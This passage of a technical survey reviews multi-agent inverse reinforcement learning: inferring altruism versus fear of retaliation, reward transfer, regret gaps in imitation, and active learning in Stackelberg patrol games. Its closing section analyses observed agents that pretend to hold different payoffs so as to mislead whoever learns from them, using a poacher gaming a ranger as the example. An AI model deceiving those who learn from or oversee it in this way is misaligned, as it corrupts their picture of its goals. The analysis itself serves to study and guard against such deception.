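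| Outwitting an opponent | 2 simulated agents | Yes | Neither alternative tested kept up in long games |
| Coordinating on the stag | 2 simulated agents | Yes | Concern for the partner |
| Reciprocity | 10 simulated agents | Only in pairs | Fixed rules, if errors are rare |
| Complementary guesses | 10 language-model agents | By prompt | Possibly more reasoning of any kind |

The results for pairs may not carry over to larger groups. Wright and Leyton-Brown used data only from two-player games, but they expect similar results with more players because earlier experiments suggest that people reason about a larger group as if it were a single opponent, without fully allowing for its members acting independently.

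The shortcut of treating the others as one person could change what a group does. Suppose a stag hunt now needs three hunters, a stag is still worth 4 to each, and each hunter chooses stag 80% of the time. A hunter who treats the other two as one person expects the hunt to succeed 80% of the time, so choosing stag seems worth 3.2, more than a hare. In fact, both others choose stag only 64% of the time, so it is worth 2.56. With nine others, all of them would choose stag only about 13% of the time, and a hunter who still treated them as one person would keep choosing stag and usually catch nothing.

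## Can an observer tell what agents want from how they respond to each other?

Agents may return favours because they care about each other or because they fear what will happen if they don't. An observer who attributes all of this behaviour to the agents' rewards will mistake a strategy for a preference.

### Two players who always cooperate

Suppose two people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in every round. An observer assumes that each player values its own payoff plus $w$ times the other's. If the observer ignores retaliation, defecting seems to earn the player 5 and the partner nothing, while cooperating earns them 3 each. Cooperation then makes sense only if

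$$3 + 3w \geq 5$$

so $w$ must be at least two thirds. The observer concludes that the players care a great deal about each other.

Purely selfish players would leave the same record if each expected the other to answer a single defection by defecting forever. Cooperating earns 3 in every round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that. Selfish players therefore cooperate if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \geq 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

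which holds when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, compared with two thirds for the partner who copies the last move.

Players may also be patient and have some feeling about each other. If both would defect forever after a first defection, they cooperate when

$$\frac{3+3w}{1-\gamma} \geq 5 + \frac{\gamma(1+w)}{1-\gamma}$$

| What the players expect after a defection | Smallest $w$ that fits constant cooperation |
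|---|---|
| No retaliation | 0.67 |
| Permanent retaliation, $\gamma = 0.4$ | 0.15 |
| Permanent retaliation, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0 |
| Permanent retaliation, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −0.76 |

In the last row, the players would still cooperate in every round even if each disliked the other enough to give up 0.75 of their own payoff to reduce the other's by 1.

An observer who models the partner can still make this mistake. Many methods assume each player expects the partner to behave as observed. Here the partner always cooperates, so defecting seems to carry no penalty. Adding the last round's moves to the state doesn't help, because the record contains no round that follows a defection. Players who believe the threat of retaliation never defect, so the observer never sees the retaliation that keeps them cooperating.

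### Separating concern from fear of retaliation

The observer needs situations where the explanations predict different choices. The table compares a player who cares about the partner with a selfish one who fears permanent retaliation. The last column describes a player like the Bayesian Reciprocator in the previous section, which cares about its partner only if it believes the partner cares too.

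| Situation | Cares about the partner ($w \geq 2/3$) | Selfish, fears retaliation | Cares if the partner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that this is the last round | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates if it trusts the partner |
| The partner cannot retaliate | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates if it trusts the partner |
| The partner defects | Keeps cooperating | Defects from then on | Stops once it loses trust |

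The last-round test works best if the players learn that a round is the last just before they play it. If selfish players know the length of the game from the start, they expect defection in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The players must also believe that their choice will have no later consequences. A selfish player who thinks the observer will use the record to choose its future partners has a reason to cooperate even in the last round, just as a keen house buyer has a reason to hide their interest.

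A machine that always cooperates is the simplest partner that cannot retaliate, but a player who cares about people may not care what a machine earns. A person who has written down all their moves in advance is a better partner, because they also cannot retaliate and the player can still help or harm them.

Players sometimes defect by accident. If each of two players slips on 2.5% of moves, about 64% of twenty-round games contain at least one slip. An observer can then see whether the partner retaliates, but not what the player expected beforehand. A player may cooperate for years because they fear retaliation from a partner who would in fact have forgiven a defection.

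No single test separates all three kinds of player. A Reciprocator that trusts its partner cooperates in the last round, as an altruist would, and eventually stops cooperating with a defector, as a selfish player would.

### Inferring altruism from different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis, who watch the same agents in different groups, also infer how much each agent cares about others. Their measure of this concern, $c_i$, equals $w$ when the group is a pair. They prove that the same two groups per agent that determine the agents' own rewards also determine each $c_i$ exactly.

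Suppose a chef stays away from the cooking pot when a colleague needs it. The chef may care about the colleague or may just dislike standing by the pot. If the chef uses the pot freely when working with someone who doesn't need it, dislike is a poor explanation.

The theorem requires a logit equilibrium with a known $\lambda$, in addition to the model's assumptions about what agents know and whom they care about. The two groups must also give the agent different enough transition probabilities. To check this, the observer places the matrix $I - \gamma T_a$ for one group beside the corresponding matrix for the other, then stacks these pairs for all actions $a$. With $|S|$ states, the result must have rank $2|S|-1$, the highest possible. The proof also assumes that the other agents' expected rewards vary between states. If a partner did equally well in every state, the agent could not help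 or harm that partner, so its concern for the partner would not show in its actions.

In principle, this approach could distinguish concern for the other player from fear of retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma. The model lets an agent's reward depend only on the state and its own action, so the state has to record the last round's moves for the payoffs to fit. Agents can then retaliate permanently, by cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting after anything else. The observer would also need to see enough mistakes to learn what follows a defection.

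The partners would also have to differ in how they retaliate. If they all retaliated in the same way, the agent would face the same transition probabilities with each of them, and the rank could not exceed $|S|$. So in a community where everyone punishes defectors in the same way, watching more pairs would not reveal who would cooperate without punishment.

### How well the altruism methods work

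Villin and Dimitrakakis test two Bayesian methods. The first computes the logit equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and asks how probable it makes the recorded actions. The second avoids solving the game. It first infers plausible policies $\pi$ for each group, then scores candidate rewards $R$ by

$$P(R \mid \pi) \propto P(R)\,\exp\!\Big(-\kappa \max_i \sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big)$$

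where $\sigma_i$ is the logit response that the candidate rewards imply for agent $i$, and $\kappa$ sets how strictly the observer expects agents to follow it. Multiplying the scores across groups combines the evidence.

One test used random three-player games with 512 states and a pool of four agents. The other used a simulated kitchen in which two of three chefs worked each shift. The chefs had different goals, such as cooking or delivering meals, and were selfish or slightly hostile. Each method received the same total number of recordings, either from one group or divided among several. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

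| | Random games | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Policy-based method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 |
| Equilibrium-based method, several groups | 0.040 | – |
| Equilibrium-based method, one group | 0.059 | – |
| Marginal Q-learning, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 |
| Adversarial IRL, one group | 3.313 | – |

Observing several groups greatly helped the policy-based method. The equilibrium-based method did nearly as well with one group as with several, even though in theory one group isn't enough to determine the rewards. Its prior and the limits on reward size probably made up for some of the missing evidence. The method was less reliable in four-player games, and its accuracy fell as the number of recordings grew.

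Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and a chosen level of concern for its colleague. Raising the level of concern reliably made the colleague better off when the rewards came from the policy-based method and several groups. When the rewards came from marginal Q-learning, raising it didn't help the colleague and sometimes did harm, because the AI partner was trying to satisfy the wrong preferences.

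These tests show that the method can measure altruism when agents fit its model. All the demonstrations came from simulated agents in logit equilibrium, and no test compared caring agents with selfish ones who cooperated only to avoid retaliation. The model also excludes Reciprocators, whose concern changes with their partner's behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on past events to future work.

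*Culturally-attuned AI* (2025) used recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked to infer separate rewards for participants who identified as Latino and those who identified as White. It measured altruism as the ratio of the value each learned reward gave to sharing to the value it gave to cooking. This ratio doesn't show whether people shared out of concern, out of politeness or in the hope of getting something back.

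### Learned rewards with new opponents

Fu and colleagues give an even simpler case of a strategy that looks like a preference. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach a junction, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. The observer sees one driver always swerve and the other always go straight, which is a Nash equilibrium.

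Fu and colleagues infer each driver's reward separately, so their method gives the first driver about 0.26 for swerving and −0.25 for going straight, whatever the other driver does. The second driver gets about 0.27 for going straight and −0.23 for swerving. These rewards reproduce the play exactly, but they remove the conflict, because both drivers now get the best outcome they can. They also make the first driver, who swerved to avoid a crash, seem to enjoy swerving. If the other driver began to swerve, the first driver would go straight under the true payoffs but not under the inferred ones.

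Fu and colleagues warn that agents trained on rewards learned in this way can behave undesirably with new players. The method doesn't detect undesirable strategies in the observed agents.

Fu and colleagues tested the problem in simulated first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder usually wins and pays its bid. The observer learned one bidder's reward from auctions against three rivals. The researchers then lowered the average amount that each rival thought the item was worth, and let the bidder and its new rivals reach equilibrium. The table gives the bidder's average payoff.

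| What guides the bidder | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| A learned reward with one unknown, the item's value | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| A reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Its original bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The neural network's reward did reasonably well against the original rivals, but against the weaker ones it lost about a fifth of the possible payoff, which was no better than keeping the old strategy. The simpler reward transferred almost perfectly.

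The simpler reward worked because the observer had supplied its structure, assuming correctly that the bidder wanted the item and disliked paying for it. However, someone who bids high to stop a rival from winning would seem to value the item more than they do, so an observer who estimates only a single unknown can mistake a social motive for a private preference.

### Followers among foraging mice

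Zhang and colleagues applied MA-UITD to pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. During training, the pairs developed stable leader and follower roles. Because a mouse's reward could depend on almost anything, Zhang and colleagues restricted it to three parts, which depended on the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own location, while the followers' depended more on being close to their partner. At a distance of 0.07, followers valued closeness more than leaders did (five pairs, $P = 0.026$). Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaders pursue places and followers want to stay near the leader.

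With only five pairs, a two-sided test that used just the direction of the differences would give $P = 0.0625$ even if the follower valued closeness more in every pair. The lower figure comes from a t-test, which also uses the size of the differences and assumes that they are roughly normally distributed.

Even if the difference is real, it may not reflect a preference for company. If both mice want only the reward and the leader usually chooses the zone, the follower has to spend its time approaching the leader to get the reward. The model adds up values for position and distance but has no separate term for both animals being in the same zone, so some of the value of arriving together could appear as a value of closeness.

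The role names may also contribute. If researchers call a mouse a follower because it moves towards its partner, a reward inferred from the same movements will favour closeness.

Beliefs offer another explanation. A mouse that is unsure which zone to choose benefits from following one that seems to know. Chen, Radulescu and Wu (2024) point out in *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* that such beliefs are subjective and often unobservable, and that animals may also reason recursively about each other's strategies. The 2026 version of their paper has "value functions" in its title, and the distinction between value and reward matters here because being near the leader has a high long-run value for any follower that expects to be rewarded there, whether or not it likes the leader's company. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future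 work to infer the mice's beliefs together with their rewards.

Studies of other rodents suggest that lasting traits and temporary roles can both matter. In *Involvement of prelimbic cortex neurons and related circuits* (2024), most rats that became leaders in a cooperation task had low anxiety beforehand, while most followers had intermediate anxiety. Followers also had more trouble understanding what the task required. The difference in anxiety existed before the rats had roles, but it may have affected how well they learned the task as much as what they wanted.

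*A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies* (2026) describes turn-taking among rats that foraged together. The researchers called whichever rat arrived first the leader for that event only, so the same rat could lead in one event and follow in the next. A fixed preference for being close to other rats would not by itself explain these role changes.

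Social rank doesn't explain following in any simple way either. *Dominance hierarchy regulates social behavior during spatial movement* (2024) found that dominant mice did not lead when groups foraged. They adjusted their behaviour to the others more than any other mice did. These tasks differ from the one that Zhang and colleagues analysed, so they can't establish why those mice followed.

Two other tests would provide better evidence. If an experimenter put two followers together and one began to choose the zones, following would look more like a role than a fixed preference. The experimenter could also let each mouse earn the reward without its partner's help. A follower that valued closeness would still tend to stay near its partner, while one that wanted only the reward would have no need to. Zhang and colleagues report neither test.

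### What an inferred social reward can claim

An inferred reward can be a useful compact description of behaviour. For the mice, a few maps and curves summarise long recordings of movement and make it easier to compare leaders with followers, whether following is a preference or a role. Zhang and colleagues also suggest comparing inferred rewards with recordings of brain activity. A match would be interesting but hard to interpret, because activity that rises as a mouse approaches its partner might reflect either the partner's company or the expected reward.

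Predicting behaviour under new conditions is a stronger claim, but it is only a useful test if the competing explanations predict different things. Suppose the two people who always cooperated are both selfish, and each moves to a new partner who also retaliates. An observer who thinks they have a $w$ of two thirds will still correctly predict that they will keep cooperating. If the new partners couldn't retaliate, the same observer would be wrong about both.

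To claim that concern for others causes the behaviour, the observer has to change what is at stake for the partner while keeping the player's payoffs and expectations the same. An experimenter could do this by pairing the player with a partner whose moves are fixed and known to the player, and varying only how much the partner earns from them. A selfish player has no reason to respond to the change, but a player who cares about the partner will cooperate more when cooperation helps the partner more.

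If the reward is food, a similar test for the mice would be to feed a follower beforehand and see whether it still stays close to its partner. If it did, closeness would probably have some value of its own to the mouse, but the mouse might have acquired that preference from always finding food beside its partner when it followed.

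## Is a reward that fits past play good enough to act on?

An observer who has inferred a reward often wants to use it, for example to train machines that take the agents' place. In the earlier example, two people cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, and an observer who ignored retaliation concluded that each valued the other's payoff at least two thirds as much as their own. If the observer trains two machines on that reward, with $w = 0.7$, they also cooperate in every round and earn 3 each. But these machines would rather cooperate even with a defector, because the defector's payoff of 5 is worth 3.5 to them, while mutual defection is worth 1.7.

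If the people were really selfish and feared permanent retaliation, nobody could gain by defecting against them. The table gives a selfish player's total discounted payoff at $\gamma = 0.9$.

| | Against one of the people | Against one of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 |

The machines reproduce the people's play and returns exactly. Under selfish payoffs, though, their Nash gap is 20, while the people's is 0.

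### Matching returns and resisting deviations

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that learns from demonstrations to recommend actions to a group, as a navigation app does for drivers. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward when everyone follows the mediator's policy $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert policy in the demonstrations. The value gap compares returns when everyone obeys:

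$$\max_i \big(J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big)$$

Drivers may ignore the app if they know a better route. The regret of a policy is the most that any one agent could gain by doing so:

$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big(J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big)$$

The deviation $\phi_i$ specifies the action agent $i$ takes in each state in place of the recommended one. A policy with no regret is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator draws each agent's recommendation independently, the policy's regret is the Nash gap. The regret gap is $\mathcal{R}(\sigma) - \mathcal{R}(\sigma_E)$.

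With a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equivalent. In a game, matching the expert's regret under every possible reward and deviation guarantees matching returns, but matching returns guarantees almost nothing about regret. To show why, Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts. For someone who defects against the machines, they are:

- the ordinary difference in returns between the people and the machines, $30 - 30 = 0$
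- the gain from defecting against the people, $14 - 30 = -16$
- the difference between defecting against the machines and defecting against the people, $50 - 14 = 36$.

The parts add up to the Nash gap of 20. Imitation can make the first part small. The third part depends on how the people would have responded to a defection, which is not in the record.

Tang and colleagues prove this with a game of $H$ steps in which a deviation at the first step leads to a state that the experts never visit. A learner can copy the experts perfectly in every other state, and so match their returns under every possible reward, yet still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to $H$, however many demonstrations of the same play it sees.

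Two algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, keep the regret gap to the order of $\epsilon u H$, where $\epsilon$ is the imitation error and $u$ reflects how much harm a single mistake can do. MALICE assumes that the demonstrations visit every state with probability at least $\beta$, and gives more weight to the states that a deviator would reach. BLADES asks the expert what it would do in those states. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded action in each state, and ordinary IRL both have bounds $1/\beta$ times as large, which is 1,000 times if the rarest state comes up once in a thousand steps.

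Neither person ever defected, so $\beta$ is zero in the prisoner's dilemma example. Only asking would help there.

### Learning an equilibrium by asking

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, worked out how much expert data a learner needs in two-player zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states. They assume the experts play a Nash equilibrium and require the learned policies to have a Nash gap of at most about $\epsilon$.

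Their hardest case has only three states. In the first, player 2 chooses between a safe state, where nobody wins anything, and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies. Suppose player 1 wins 3 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. An expert in player 1's role who tosses a fair coin wins 1 on average, so player 2 stays away and the record contains no play from the matching-pennies state. Someone imitating the expert might play heads there every time, and player 2 could then go there, play tails and win 1.

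This deviation would be a mistake against the expert, so the record has to cover every state that someone might visit to exploit a badly trained imitator, not just those a sensible opponent might visit. Freihaut and colleagues measure this by $C_{\max}$, which is large if a best response to some policy would often lead to states that are rare in the record. A passive method, which learns only from recordings, needs at least about $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ samples. Behaviour cloning needs at most about $C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$, so no other passive method's requirement can grow more slowly as $\epsilon$ shrinks. When $C_{\max}$ is infinite, every passive method has some game in which its expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$.

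Their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, avoids $C_{\max}$ by querying the expert. It first explores without using any rewards. For every state and step, it trains one player to reach that state while the expert plays the other side. It then collects the expert's actions in the states that these explorers reach, and copies them. The number of queries is of order

$$\frac{H^7\, S^3 A^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the larger player's number of actions. MURMAIL, an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers, needed a number that grew as $1/\epsilon^8$. Halving the permitted Nash gap multiplies MAIL-WARM's bound by 4 and MURMAIL's by 256.

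No method can improve on the $1/\epsilon^2$ scaling, but the formula's other factors are very large. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, it gives eight trillion queries for $\epsilon = 0.1$. This is an upper bound, so the real requirement may be much lower.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* extends the approach to linear Markov games. When the others play the expert policy, a player's rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and the player's own action. The features must also be rich enough to express the expert's policy. The explorer earns a made-up reward for reaching combinations of features that the data covers poorly. The number of queries no longer depends on the number of states and is of order $H^7 d^4 B^4/\epsilon^2$, where $B$ bounds the size of the unknown coefficients.

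Recordings can also be sufficient when the features are good, because behaviour cloning may still act well in an unrecorded state that resembles recorded ones. In a race between two agents on a three-by-three grid, behaviour cloning fitted the training data perfectly but left a large Nash gap with two of the three sets of features. With the third set, which came from a neural network, the gap fell to zero. The interactive algorithm succeeded with both sets on which behaviour cloning had failed. It learned faster with 80 features than with 288, as the bound predicts.

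A neural-network version closed the Nash gap in noughts and crosses but did less well in Connect4, where the first player can always win with perfect play. As first player, it won 21% of games against an opponent trained to beat it, while behaviour cloning won none. Against the weakest opponent tested, it won 97% and behaviour cloning won 54%. The neural-network version was much better than behaviour cloning but still easy to exploit, since it lost most of the games it could have won against the trained opponent.

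### Choosing how to play in order to learn

A ranger can't ask a poacher what they would do in every part of a park, but can vary the patrols and watch how the poacher responds. Bergerault and colleagues model this as a repeated Stackelberg game between the leader and follower described earlier.

The Nash gap is a poor measure of success here, because it assumes that the other player stays put when the leader changes policy. Bergerault and colleagues instead measure how much the leader loses compared with the best policy it could have committed to:

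$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\mu) = \max_{\mu'} J(\mu', \nu_{\mu'}) - J(\mu, \nu_\mu)$$

Here $J$ is the leader's expected payoff, and $\nu_\mu$ is the follower's logit response to the leader's policy $\mu$ under the follower's true reward. The leader doesn't need to know that reward exactly, as long as the policy it computes from the inferred reward does well against the real follower.

The proof that one fixed policy may not be enough uses a game in which a leader and a follower each choose left or right. The leader gets 1 if the follower goes left. One kind of follower gets 0.75 for matching the leader's choice and 0.25 otherwise. Another kind has these payoffs reversed. If the leader always chooses by tossing a fair coin, both kinds are indifferent, so each goes left half the time. The leader then can't learn which kind it faces, even from unlimited observations.

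At $\lambda = 2$, if the leader always goes left, a matching follower goes left 73% of the time and an opposing follower 27% of the time. The best policy against one follower is the worst against the other, and no policy keeps the loss below 0.23 against both. Changing the coin's bias in advance doesn't remove the problem, because Bergerault and colleagues can construct a similar pair of followers for any policy the leader fixes.

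To measure how much a leader policy would reveal, suppose the follower's reward is $\phi(a,b)\cdot\omega$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\omega$. Let $\psi_\mu(b)$ be the features of the follower's action $b$, averaged over the leader's policy. The Fisher information from one round is

$$I_\mu(\omega) = \lambda^2\, \mathrm{Cov}_{b \sim \nu_\mu}\big(\psi_\mu(b)\big)$$

A round is informative if the follower's likely responses differ in their average features. The example needs only one feature, which is 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Its weight is 0.5 for a matching follower and −0.5 for an opposing one. If the leader chooses by coin toss, both responses match half the time, so the information is zero. If the leader always goes left, the information is about 0.79 per round. After 100 such rounds, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.11, so the leader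 can easily tell a matching follower from an opposing one.

The algorithm starts with a warm-up that spreads its policies over everything the follower's responses could reveal. In each later round, it finds the weights $\hat\omega$ that make the responses so far most probable. It then commits to the policy that maximises

$$\mathrm{Trace}\big(G^{-1} I_\mu(\hat\omega)\big)$$

where $G$ is the total information collected so far, evaluated at $\hat\omega$. Dividing by $G$ favours policies that reveal combinations of weights about which the leader still knows little. After seeing the follower's response, the algorithm updates the estimate and repeats. Errors that barely change the follower's response to the policies the leader would actually use cost the leader little, so the algorithm can tolerate them.

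With $K$ rounds after the warm-up, the leader's loss is with high probability at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the lower bound, Bergerault and colleagues use a game in which only one of the leader's $d$ actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants. For $d \geq 32$ and $K \geq 4d$, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

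for some choice of that action, where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest payoff. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.2% of $R_{\max}$.

The two bounds fall at the same rate as $K$ grows, but they differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. The earlier bound on the expected loss, of order $\sqrt{d/K}$, would remove this factor. Bergerault and colleagues say that it follows from the high-probability bound by a standard argument. But averaging over the chance of failure doesn't remove the extra $\sqrt{d}$, so it seems unsettled whether the algorithm has the best possible dependence on the number of features.

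### The anti-poaching test

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The simulation uses recorded elephant movements. The ranger chooses among 23 patrol schedules and the poacher among 23 places to hunt. The poacher's reward for a place depends on three features: its value, how much of it the patrol covers, and the product of the two. Under the true weights for these features, complete coverage removes two thirds of a place's value to the poacher.

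The researchers compared active selection with choosing a new random patrol policy each round, keeping one random policy throughout, and three methods that watch an expert play a fixed policy. Over 50 runs of up to 1,600 observed poacher actions, active selection roughly matched or beat them all. The best fixed-expert method came close on the ranger's original objective. Active selection had a clearer advantage when the researchers gave the ranger ten new objectives, such as protecting different areas, and planned new patrols with the same inferred reward.

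The theory also seems to greatly overestimate how long the warm-up needs to be. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its formula gives roughly 100,000 rounds for this park if the assumed limit on the size of the weights equals their true size. The experiment used 50 rounds, and leaving them out made little difference.

The poachers were simulated logit responders, and the observer already knew which three features mattered to them. Real poachers may care about something else, such as the distance to a road. Bergerault and colleagues leave open how a leader should explore in games with many stages, where its actions also affect which states come next.

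### Learning while playing

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the learner in a multi-stage game. The learner observes its own reward but not the expert's, and the two rewards may be related in any way. A car and a pedestrian at a junction, for example, both want to avoid a collision but are going to different places.

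The BISIRL algorithm works in two nested loops. The learner records its play with the expert, and the inner loop adjusts an estimate of the expert's reward to make the recorded play more probable. The outer loop changes how the learner plays so that it earns more of its true reward, taking into account how the change would affect the estimate of the expert's reward. It does this by adjusting a second, artificial reward for the learner, so that the two players' policies always come from the same game. Computing the exact gradient for the outer loop takes time proportional to the square of the game's length. BISIRL approximates the gradient using random changes to the parameters, which takes time proportional to the length.

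Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer problem falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds of the outer loop. The learner therefore approaches a point where small changes don't help, although a quite different policy might do better. If the expert's reward is linear, they also show that the difference in return between the learned expert policy and the expert's own shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Neither result bounds the Nash gap.

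The table shows returns from two of the four test environments. In the deception task, two allied agents try to keep an adversary from finding out which of two landmarks is the target. The allies are the learner and the adversary is the expert. In the other, a robot has to move around a person.

| | Deception: learner | Deception: expert | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards known | 5.03 | −18.91 | −20.22 | −12.98 |
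| BISIRL | 4.84 | −19.53 | −21.09 | −13.16 |
| Learner assumes a shared reward | 7.59 | −13.05 | −54.20 | −38.09 |
| Passive IRL | 13.09 | −22.19 | −101.45 | −41.40 |

BISIRL came close to the returns that the true rewards produce. Mao and colleagues tested the learned policies for both sides against each other, so the allies' 13.09 with passive IRL isn't a success. It probably means that the learned adversary was weak. The test also doesn't show how BISIRL's learner would fare against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

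### When the agent knows it is being studied

The methods so far assume that the observed agent chooses actions for their immediate purpose. An agent that knows someone is learning from it may also choose actions to influence what the observer learns.

In cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the person gathers food for one day while the robot watches, and then the robot gathers for the person for ten days. The person can go to a large mixed patch, worth 5, or a smaller one with only mushrooms, worth 4. The robot must then choose each day between mushrooms, worth 4 to this person, and berries, worth nothing. If the person goes to the mixed patch, the robot has to guess, and the expected total is $5 + 10 \times 2 = 25$. If the person goes to the mushroom patch,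 the robot can learn what they like, and the total is $4 + 10 \times 4 = 44$.

A robot that doesn't realise it is being taught would still learn to gather mushrooms, but it would infer that the small patch was worth at least 5 to the person. It might then walk too far for mushrooms or pay too much for them.

A follower whose interests oppose the leader's has a reason to mislead. In research on follower deception in Stackelberg games, the follower responds as if it had different payoffs, so that the leader commits to a policy that suits the follower. Suppose a poacher gets 6 from an unguarded northern site, 3 from an unguarded southern one and nothing from a guarded one. The ranger can guard one site at a time and wants to minimise the poacher's gain. A ranger who knows these values guards the north two thirds of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average of 2 per round at either site.

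Now suppose the ranger studies the poacher first, guarding each site half the time, and the poacher hunts as if the values were the other way round. The poacher earns 1.5 per round by going south instead of 3 by going north. After the study, the ranger guards the north only a third of the time, so the poacher can go there and earn 4 per round. The poacher gives up 1.5 per round during the study and gains 2 per round afterwards, and so comes out ahead if the ranger keeps the new policy for more than three quarters as long as the study lasted. The inferred reward fits every choice in the study, and a longer study would only make the ranger more confident in it.

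The guarantees described above depend on the observed agent's honesty in different ways:

- Tang and colleagues compare the learner with whatever policy the expert shows. If the expert pretends, their bounds still hold, but the learner may be copying a policy that is easy to exploit.
- MAIL-WARM and its linear extension guarantee a small Nash gap only if the expert's answers come from a real equilibrium. An expert who changes an answer to teach or to mislead breaks this assumption.
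- The guarantee from Bergerault and colleagues excludes a follower who teaches or is still learning, as well as one who disguises its preferences.
- Mao and colleagues assume that the expert acts on its true reward throughout, so their guarantees don't cover an expert who teaches or pretends either.

Cooperative IRL allows for teaching, but by giving both agents the same reward it assumes away this reason to deceive.

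A ranger who keeps testing after the study has some protection. With the north guarded exactly a third of the time, a poacher with the pretended values would be indifferent between the sites, so a hunt in the north doesn't show whether the poacher is pretending. If the ranger guards the north slightly more often, a poacher with those values would go south. A pretending poacher would then have to stop hunting in the north to keep up the pretence, even though the aim of pretending was to hunt there.
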